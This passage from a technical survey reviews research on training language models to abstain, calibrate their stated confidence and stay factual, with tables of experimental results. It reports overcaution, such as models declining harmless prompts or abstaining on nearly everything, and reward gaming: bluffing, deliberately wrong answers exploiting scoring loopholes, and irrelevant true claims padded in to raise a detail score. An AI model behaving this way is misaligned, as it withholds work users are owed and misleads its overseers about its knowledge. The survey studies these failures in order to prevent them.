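where $c$ and $w$ are the trained model's percentages of right and wrong answers, and $c_0$ and $w_0$ are the untrained model's. This is the penalty score again, with $L$ set to the untrained model's ratio of right to wrong answers. Here that ratio is about 2, which gives the last column of the table. Random abstention shrinks $c$ and $w$ by the same factor and scores zero, so a positive score means that the trained model did better than random abstention.

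That makes it a sensible measure, but it applies the same penalty for an error whatever the product does. If a wrong answer loses half a point, plain relabelling scores higher than the two refinements, which both score lower than no training.

The gains also shrink on questions from other datasets. Llama-3-8B trained with GRAIT on TriviaQA scored −4.4 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, which is worse than if the original model had abstained at random. Fine-tuning itself caused some of the damage, since a copy trained on ordinary answers scored −11.7.

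How the developer trains the model can matter more than how they choose the data. With plain relabelling on TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B abstained on 40% of questions in the CRaFT paper, where all the weights were trained, and on 12% in the GRAIT paper, where only a small set of added weights was trained (a method called LoRA). Other details may also have differed, but a developer shouldn't expect a published abstention rate to hold under a different training method. The labels don't transfer safely between models either, because they record what one particular model knew. *KARL* (2026) also notes this limitation. An and colleagues try to improve the labels by basing them on the model's internal beliefs.

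### Confident errors are harder to train away

Abstention training relies on a model's errors sharing features that the model can learn to recognise. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that only one kind of error meets this condition.

Their example of the other kind is a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but it comes from a real association. A model that gives Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person called Brenda Johnston has no comparable association to draw on. To separate the two kinds, Cheang and colleagues stopped the model from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if the predictions changed more than they did for the average right answer.

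They then trained two copies of Llama-3-8B to refuse, each on 1,000 errors of one kind plus 1,000 right answers left unchanged. They tested each copy on 200 new examples of each kind. The copy trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions the original model answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse an associated error than a right answer. Training on associated errors didn't solve the problem, as that copy refused 33% of them and 23.5% of the unassociated ones.

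A simple confidence cut-off wouldn't catch these errors either. The probability of the answer separated associated errors from right answers no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.86 for unassociated errors. CRaFT may even make the problem worse, because it keeps the failures the model was least certain about and so probably leaves most associated errors out of the training set.

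The mix of errors depends on how well known the subject is. Among the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 52% of answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among the least popular, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%, in the same order. If the refusal rates above held in both groups, training would remove about 15 right and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions on popular subjects, but only 1 or 2 right and 77 wrong on obscure ones. A test set full of obscure people could make the training look much better than it would to users who ask about famous people. The study used only short fill-in-the-blank prompts, so results may differ for longer answers.

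### Some models learn to choose the abstention option

A model can also learn to abstain because the prompt offers that option. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) studied small models of the kind that run on phones, many of them distilled (trained on a larger model's outputs). The abstention examples came from a test of social bias. Each question asks which of two people did something, and "unknown" is the correct answer when the text doesn't say.

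Rath mixed abstention examples into about 52,000 ordinary training prompts for SmolLM2-1.7B, then tested the model on 2,376 answerable school science questions. With four options, the model got 77% right after training with 1% abstention examples and 75% with 7%, about the same as the original model's 76%. Rath then added a fifth option, "Cannot be determined". The original model chose it on 14% of questions, and a copy with ordinary fine-tuning chose it on 3%. The model trained with 1% abstention examples chose it on 63% of questions. The one trained with 7% chose it on 95%, so its accuracy was only 4%.

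Rath calls this abstention-option capture. The models hadn't forgotten any science, so a test without the abstention option would not detect the problem. When each unanswerable example was paired with an answerable twin, which should teach the distinction, one model still chose the option 36% of the time. Using several answer formats avoided capture but did not preserve the original model's correct abstentions.

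Ordinary fine-tuning also raised the rate at which Phi-3.5-mini chose "Unknown" on harder science questions, from 3.5% to 20%. SmolLM2-360M chose "Unknown" on 93% of those questions before Rath trained it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Triangular", and models chose those words at rates within 6.2 percentage points of the original. An evaluator therefore needs to compare a trained model's rate with its rate before training. Rath's largest trained model had 3.8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how far the result extends to bigger ones.

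Changing the prompt can also stop a model from abstaining. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

### Effects on harmless requests and other tasks

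Very few experiments check whether abstention training makes a model decline harmless requests. Itai and colleagues note that researchers have only recently begun to compare the internal mechanisms behind different kinds of abstention. The most direct behavioural test comes from Son and colleagues, who trained three models with CRaFT alone while preparing their study of how abstention and safety refusal overlap. They tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look alarming, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

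| Model | Harmless prompts declined | Unsafe prompts declined | Maths problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26% → 60% | 100% → 97% | 66% → 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% → 55% | 99% → 95% | 63% → 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% → 69% | 78% → 100% | 48% → 45% |

The first two models became much more likely to decline harmless prompts, and they lost more than 20 points in maths even though their MMLU scores rose slightly. This may not be over-refusal, because the grading prompts that Son and colleagues published treat "I don't know" and a safety refusal alike, so the models may have been abstaining. The maths scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions either, and the study had no copy trained on ordinary answers for comparison. Some starting figures are also odd. Before this training, the Llama model declined every unsafe prompt in XSTest but only 21% of the openly harmful requests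 in another test, AdvBench.

The order of training made a large difference. When Son and colleagues followed CRaFT with safety training designed to reduce needless refusals, the Llama model declined only 15% of harmless prompts and its maths score recovered to 67%. When CRaFT came after the safety training, the model declined 75% and scored 35%. Developers are more likely to face this second order, because most models they might want to teach to abstain have already had safety training.

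*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work showing that later training can also weaken abstention. This can be an improvement. After the added safety training, Gemma's abstention rate on TriviaQA fell from 37% to 24%, and its correct answers rose from 53% to 67% with no increase in wrong ones.

There is even less evidence on instruction following. The CRaFT and GRAIT papers tested only question answering, and a maths score can't show whether a model still keeps to a requested format or length. Developers who care about instruction following will have to test it directly.

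### Signs of failure and how to check for them

| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The model abstains on questions it used to answer correctly | Compare replies question by question, and include a copy trained on the same questions with ordinary answers |
| Abstention spreads to unfamiliar subjects | Leave one subject out of training and calculate its over-abstention rate separately |
| Confident errors survive | On well-known subjects, compare the abstention rate on the untrained model's confident errors with the rate on its right answers |
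| The model takes any abstention option | Ask answerable multiple-choice questions with and without "Cannot be determined", then with a meaningless word in its place |
| Abstention depends on an instruction | Remove the instruction, and also test the exact prompt that the product will use |
| The model declines harmless requests | Run alarming-looking but harmless prompts, and label "I don't know" separately from safety refusals |
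| Other skills decline | Test maths and format instructions, and read the failures to see whether the model abstained or made a mistake |
| A later round of training undoes the result | Repeat all of these checks on the final model |

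## Check reinforcement learning for guessing, over-caution and miscalibration

In supervised abstention training, the labels can go out of date as the model learns. Reinforcement learning avoids this by grading the model's current answers throughout training. Its side effects depend mainly on the scoring rule. The model learns to guess if the rule rewards only right answers, and it can end up abstaining on everything if the penalty for wrong answers is too large.

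### Why a right-or-wrong reward removes abstention

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a grader gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

$A_i$ is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

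Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". A right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so training doesn't favour the abstention. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstention and the wrong answer both score below the group's average. Training with this reward can therefore discourage abstention but never encourage it. When Wei and colleagues trained a model this way, its abstention rate quickly fell to almost zero.

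TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the advantage of the "I don't know" reply in three possible groups.

| Answers in the group | Right-or-wrong reward | TruthRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 "I don't know", 1 wrong | 0 | +1.00 |
| 1 right, 1 "I don't know", 2 wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 3 right, 1 "I don't know" | −1.73 | −1.73 |

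With TruthRL's reward, an abstention beats the group average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is the 50% threshold for $L=1$ from earlier, applied to each group. (Wei and colleagues call any group with both an abstention and a right answer "anti-abstention", but the second row shows that such a group can still favour abstaining.)

### What TruthRL gained and lost

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B without retrieved documents. Each abstention rate is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

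| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own selected reasoning | 23.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% | 33% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% | 26% |
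| Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback | 16.5% | 39.1% | 44.4% | 30% |
| TruthRL with a right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

Compared with prompting, TruthRL gave about 4 fewer right answers and about 48 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Abstaining at random at the same rate would have lost about 14 right answers and removed about 38 wrong ones, so the model was much better than chance at choosing which questions to skip.

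The copy trained with a right-or-wrong reward is a stricter comparison because it had the same kind of training. Per 100 questions, TruthRL gave 10 fewer right answers than that copy, a loss of about a third, and 58 fewer wrong ones. A developer should accept that trade if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 17% of the benefit from a right one.

R-Tuning removed slightly more wrong answers than TruthRL but kept only about half as many right ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, R-Tuning scores higher on average only when a wrong answer loses more than about 5.5 points. But even when a wrong answer loses 1 point, R-Tuning scored slightly higher on two of the four question sets. TruthRL's selective accuracy was 74% on CRAG, but 48% on Natural Questions and 40% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions on which it abstained 91% of the time.

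The pattern was similar for Llama-3.1-8B and when the models had documents to read. Each cell gives the percentages right, wrong and abstained.

| Method | Llama, no documents | Qwen, documents | Llama, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32 / 53 / 15 | 39 / 47 / 15 | 38 / 54 / 8 |
| R-Tuning | 20 / 34 / 47 | 38 / 36 / 27 | 40 / 49 / 11 |
| TruthRL with a right-or-wrong reward | 37 / 63 / 0 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 52 / 48 / 0 |
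| TruthRL | 31 / 21 / 49 | 38 / 15 / 48 | 44 / 19 / 37 |

The first column is the best evidence that TruthRL does more than move the threshold for answering. R-Tuning and TruthRL abstained at nearly the same rate, but TruthRL got 11 more right and 13 fewer wrong per 100 questions.

Wei and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that was not used in the training. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original model's 83.0%. Abstention training may not fully explain R-Tuning's low score, because a copy of the original model fine-tuned on ordinary reference answers got only 16.3% right.

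### Too large a penalty can end in total abstention

A developer can make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $a$, answering pays when

$$p-(1-p)>a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1+a}{2}$$

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses this scheme with an adjustable $a$. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, using Llama-3.1-8B with documents.

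| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 removed about 1 right answer and 7 or 8 wrong ones per 100 questions. Moving from 0 to +0.5 removed 6 right answers and fewer than 4 wrong ones. About 63% of the answers removed in the second step would have been right, which fits a threshold moving from 50% to 75%.

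Those changes were gradual, but such changes can also be sudden. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty $L$ for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so answering and abstaining had the same expected score when $L$ was about 2.3.

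| Penalty $L$ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight tries before training. It should have kept answering those, according to the threshold formula. The formula treats each question separately, but a training step on one problem also changes the model's replies to others. Training favours "I don't know" on problems the model often gets wrong, and this preference can spread to problems it can solve.

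The model also got better at maths during training, so Bottman and Oblomkov describe the outcome as a race between rising accuracy and growing abstention. At a penalty of 2.9, accuracy on attempted problems passed the required 75% within 40 steps, and the model kept answering. At 9.4, accuracy had reached only 77% to 80% when the model stopped answering, and GRPO has no answer to reinforce once a group contains only abstentions.

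This suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it after the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on logic puzzles, where an honest reply needed a checkable proof and a bluff earned a smaller, guaranteed reward. They first trained a model under terms that favoured honesty, then made those terms less favourable. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Models trained on the less favourable terms from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and none recovered beyond 47%. Nobody has yet shown that the schedule works for abstention.

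Wei and colleagues' Qwen model also started below the 50% accuracy its reward required. Without documents, it was right on only 39% of the CRAG questions it attempted, but after training it still answered about a third of them. Perhaps models can recognise an unfamiliar fact more easily than they can predict a mistake in arithmetic. Neither study tests that explanation, so a developer should watch the abstention rate during training as well as at the end.

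The grader can cause over-caution too. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to judge whether an answer matched the reference. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model had a hallucination rate of only 3.6% on CRAG, but it got essentially no questions right, which implies that it abstained on about 96%. A strict rule may mark a right answer as wrong because the wording differs, and abstaining can then score higher than answering correctly.

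### Training for correctness can erode abstention

Many developers use reinforcement learning to improve maths and coding, without trying to change how often models abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition maths problems and then gave them problems with no determinable answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of one such set before training and 8% afterwards. All four models abstained less after training, and the largest relative drops exceeded 80%.

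Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded the response "I don't know" on those. The first three rows below give the abstention rate on unanswerable questions, and the others give accuracy on answerable maths problems.

| Test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
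|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Olympiad problems | 25% | 23% |
| Minerva (undergraduate problems) | 23% | 19% |
| AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% |

The mixture clearly restores abstention, but the 99% figure doesn't show that the model learned the limits of its factual knowledge, because every factual question was unanswerable, as in the R-Tuning tests. The training problems also contained errors. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the rewritten problems and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable, so the model may have learned from some of the others to abstain on problems it could solve.

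No single proportion of unanswerable problems suited every model. With 10%, the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model abstained on only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, and it needed about 30% to abstain reliably. When half the problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable maths fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in *AbstentionBench*, using 20 models and 20 datasets that cover false premises, missing details, outdated facts and questions with no known answer. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science. But developers trained both on written-out reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

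Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention generally improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell when reinforcement learning with a correctness reward began. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

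When Kirichenko and colleagues let the reasoning model s1.1 think for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. The final answer often left out doubts expressed in the reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the truth from the activations of a model that had learned to bluff. These findings suggest that correctness training mostly changes how a model acts on its uncertainty.

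A system prompt that listed situations calling for abstention raised the abstention rate without causing much needless abstention, so this easy remedy is worth trying first. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply with caveats as an abstention, so some of their abstentions would be hedged answers under the labels used here.

Newer models still often fail to distinguish tasks they should carry out from tasks they shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* gave 17 models pairs of tasks, one they should carry out and a nearly identical one they should decline or ask about. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Skill at carrying out tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining. The benchmark doesn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much that training contributed to these results.

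### Abstain-R1 rewards a useful explanation

A bare "I don't know" gives the user little to work with. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model to name the missing information as well. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then used GRPO with the problems created by Shi and colleagues, about 30% of them unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

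| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with the right explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a wrong explanation or none | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

This reward favours guessing over abstaining on any question that has an answer, however unlikely the model is to get it right. It trains the model to detect defective questions, which is a different skill from detecting when its own answer is likely to be wrong.

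On a mixed test, the trained model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained the problem on 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. False "I don't know" replies to answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, but that still means one in five. (Some of these questions may have been beyond the model, so the over-abstention rate could be higher or lower.)

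Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions. That is true relative to the original model, but they also trained a copy without any unanswerable questions. That copy answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly and wrongly said "I don't know" to 0.5%. Compared with it, the model that learned to abstain gave about 10 fewer right answers and about 10 fewer wrong ones per 100 answerable questions.

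Removing the penalty for false abstention raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 82.4%, but it also raised false "I don't know" replies to 36.2% and lowered accuracy to 46.1%.

The gains were smaller on Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in training, where abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%. Putting five worked examples in the original model's prompt raised abstention on the main test to 59.2%, with 23.2% false "I don't know" replies and 50.4% accuracy. A developer should try this before reinforcement learning.

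### Reward honest confidence

Developers can also have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. The product can then hide answers below a chosen confidence level, which developers can change without retraining the model.

An ordinary correctness reward does not encourage a model to report its confidence accurately because, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, a wrong answer earns the same reward whether the model's confidence is high or low. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362.

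Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the reward, a method they call RLCR. If $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=o-(q-o)^2$$

Suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.49 when it states 70% confidence, 0.45 when it states 50%, and 0.40 when it states 100%. When $q=p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

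The reward needs both parts because the Brier score alone leaves the loophole mentioned earlier, in which a model gives wrong answers with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, doing this earns 0, which is never more than the expected reward of $p^2$ for an honest attempt. Some other proper scoring rules don't prevent it. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward when the model is less than about 65% likely to be right, so a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward.

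Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on maths and on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer the questions. They measured *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
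|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Maths: supervised warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

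On the training task, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Calibration also improved on other tasks, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was still large, at 21 to 25 percentage points. A product that shows users "90% confident" would need a separate calibration check on the kinds of questions it handles.

The last row shows the risk of testing only the trained task. A supervised warm-up on 500 examples gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other tasks fell below the original model's. Damani and colleagues suggest that the warm-up erased some of what the model had learned.

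Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a confidence cut-off will separate right answers from wrong ones. On maths, RLCR's confidence had an AUROC of 0.67. A classifier trained to judge the correctness-trained model's answers had the same calibration error but an AUROC of 0.78. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR was slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.60 against the classifier's 0.55. The classifier needs a second large model, but it leaves the answers unchanged.

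RLCR also makes replies longer. On HotpotQA they averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after correctness training, because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty. Skipping the analysis reduced the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09, a trade-off many developers would accept.

However, the later paper *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods improved Qwen3-8B's calibration but lowered its accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training can reinforce only the confidence values a model already produces. A model that almost never outputs "30%" has few chances to learn when 30% would be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to improve the training signal by using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final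 answer.

### Sycophancy and over-refusal remain untested

Wei, Shi, Kirichenko, Damani, Liang and their colleagues did not measure unsupported yielding or over-refusal, and neither did Bottman and Oblomkov. Kirichenko and colleagues come closest to testing sycophancy, with questions based on false premises, but no user in those tests objects to a correct answer. Liang and colleagues state that safety risks are outside their scope.

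The studies tested general helpfulness only partially. Wei and colleagues checked maths after training on factual questions, and Damani and colleagues checked reply length and accuracy on several other tasks. Liang and colleagues graded explanations of what was missing, which is one part of helpfulness. None of them tested whether the trained model still wrote good advice or followed detailed instructions. A developer who runs those tests should use a copy trained with an ordinary correctness reward as the control.

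## Check long-form factuality training for lost detail and added hedging

A model asked for a biography may write thirty statements, some true and some false, so it can become more factual without refusing the request. It can leave out the false statements, but it can also leave out true ones or add "possibly" to all of them. A single accuracy figure won't show which of these happened.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

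The usual way to measure the factuality of a long answer is to split it into small claims and check each one. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) uses a tool called FActScore. One language model extracts claims such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and another checks each claim against a Wikipedia article. The score is the share of claims that the article supports. VeriScore, a later tool, searches the web for evidence, so it can cover more topics.

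These tools make mistakes, but they can detect real improvements. Tian and colleagues also paid people to check a model's biographies before and after factuality training. The checkers put accuracy at 58% before and 85% after, while FActScore's estimates were 67% and 92%.

A larger problem is that the score doesn't reflect how much an answer contains. Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, 16 of them true, and a shorter one makes 10 claims, 9 of them true. The shorter answer scores 90% against 80%, but it has 7 fewer true claims and only 3 fewer false ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a true claim does good. Deleting 10 of the 20 claims at random would leave 8 true and 2 false on average, so the shorter answer is only slightly better than a random cut.

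One remedy is to add a recall term, which measures how much of the expected information the answer supplies. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use the version from VeriScore. If an answer has $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported, and a good answer should have about $K$ supported claims, then

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

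Another remedy is to reward detail directly. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use the reward

$$\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu W$$

where $W$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and of the judge's preference.

| Score | 16 true of 20 | 9 true of 10 |
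|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| $F_1$ with $K=16$ | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| $F_1$ with $K=8$ | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Detail reward, $\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0$ | 1.045 | 1.048 |
| Detail reward, $\lambda=0.2$, $\mu=0$ | 1.33 | 1.28 |

The recall term ranks the longer answer first only if $K$ is at least 11. Evaluators usually set one $K$ for a whole dataset, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues criticise as semi-arbitrary. A $K$ that suits answers about a head of state will be too high for answers about a minor painter.

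The detail term reverses the ranking only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.106, and the experiments used values no higher than 0.1. The judge's preference has more influence. With $\mu=0.1$ and no detail term, the longer answer would score 0.86 and the shorter one 0.82 if the judge chose the longer answer over the reference and the reference over the shorter one.

### Early methods used pairs of answers

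Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each one only on its share of true claims, and paired them up. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The model didn't become less informative, even though the score didn't reward detail. Llama-2-7B's biographies averaged 17.1 true and 2.0 false claims, compared with 12.2 true and 5.2 false after ordinary fine-tuning.

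The gains were smaller for the chat version of Llama-2, which is closer to what most developers would start with. Its biographies went from 19.0 true and 6.4 false claims to 19.9 true and 4.1 false, and its medical answers barely changed. GPT-4 rated the factuality-trained Llama-2 answers as less conversational in 66% of 32 comparisons, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. The study didn't test whether the models still followed general instructions.

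In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran that test on Llama-2-70B. They first fine-tuned it on human-written answers, then compared several kinds of preference training. The last column gives each model's win rate on general instructions against the helpfulness-trained model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
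| Fine-tuning only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27% |
| Then helpfulness pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| Then factuality pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 41% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51% |

Training on factuality alone made answers to general instructions about a fifth shorter than helpfulness training did, and the judge rated them lower. FLAME avoids this by using a model to identify which requests need a factual answer. For those requests, it replaces the human-written training answers with answers from the model being trained, and it adds factuality preference pairs to the usual helpfulness pairs. When Lin and colleagues applied the factuality pairs to every request instead, the win rate fell from 52% to 47% in a version that wasn't fine-tuned on the model's own answers.

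A pilot with Llama-2-7B supports replacing human answers with the model's own, because training on more accurate answers made the model less accurate. When Lin and colleagues used biographies written with retrieved documents as the preferred answers, the trained model produced 34.9 false facts per biography. When they chose the preferred answers from the model's own attempts, it produced 20.7. They suggest that training a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to state other things it doesn't know.

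### Reinforcement learning can keep the detail, with the right reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described in the previous section, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of their reward. They tested the resulting models on six sets of long-answer questions. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the original model's to determine a win rate.

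| Reward | Share true | True claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 44% |
| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 75% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 37% |
| Accuracy and judge | 68% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 52% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 46% |

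The model in the third row has the best accuracy and gives more detail than the original, but it has the lowest win rate. It had learned to add true statements that were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. Counting true claims doesn't reveal this problem, so an evaluator also needs to check whether each claim helps answer the question.

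The paper's main model was trained with the accuracy and judge terms but no detail term. It produced 23% more true claims than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones. But the study used no human raters and didn't report maths or coding scores.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. This strongly favors shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is entirely correct only 12% of the time, while one with 3 claims is entirely correct 73% of the time. Both answers in the earlier example would probably earn 0.

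A separate KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour, protects the detail. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made it too weak in one test, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, almost entirely by losing false claims. The number of true claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

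They also ran ten other skill tests. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge answers to general requests, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and length.

| Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 | 87.2 | 61.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 | 88.7 | 59.6 |
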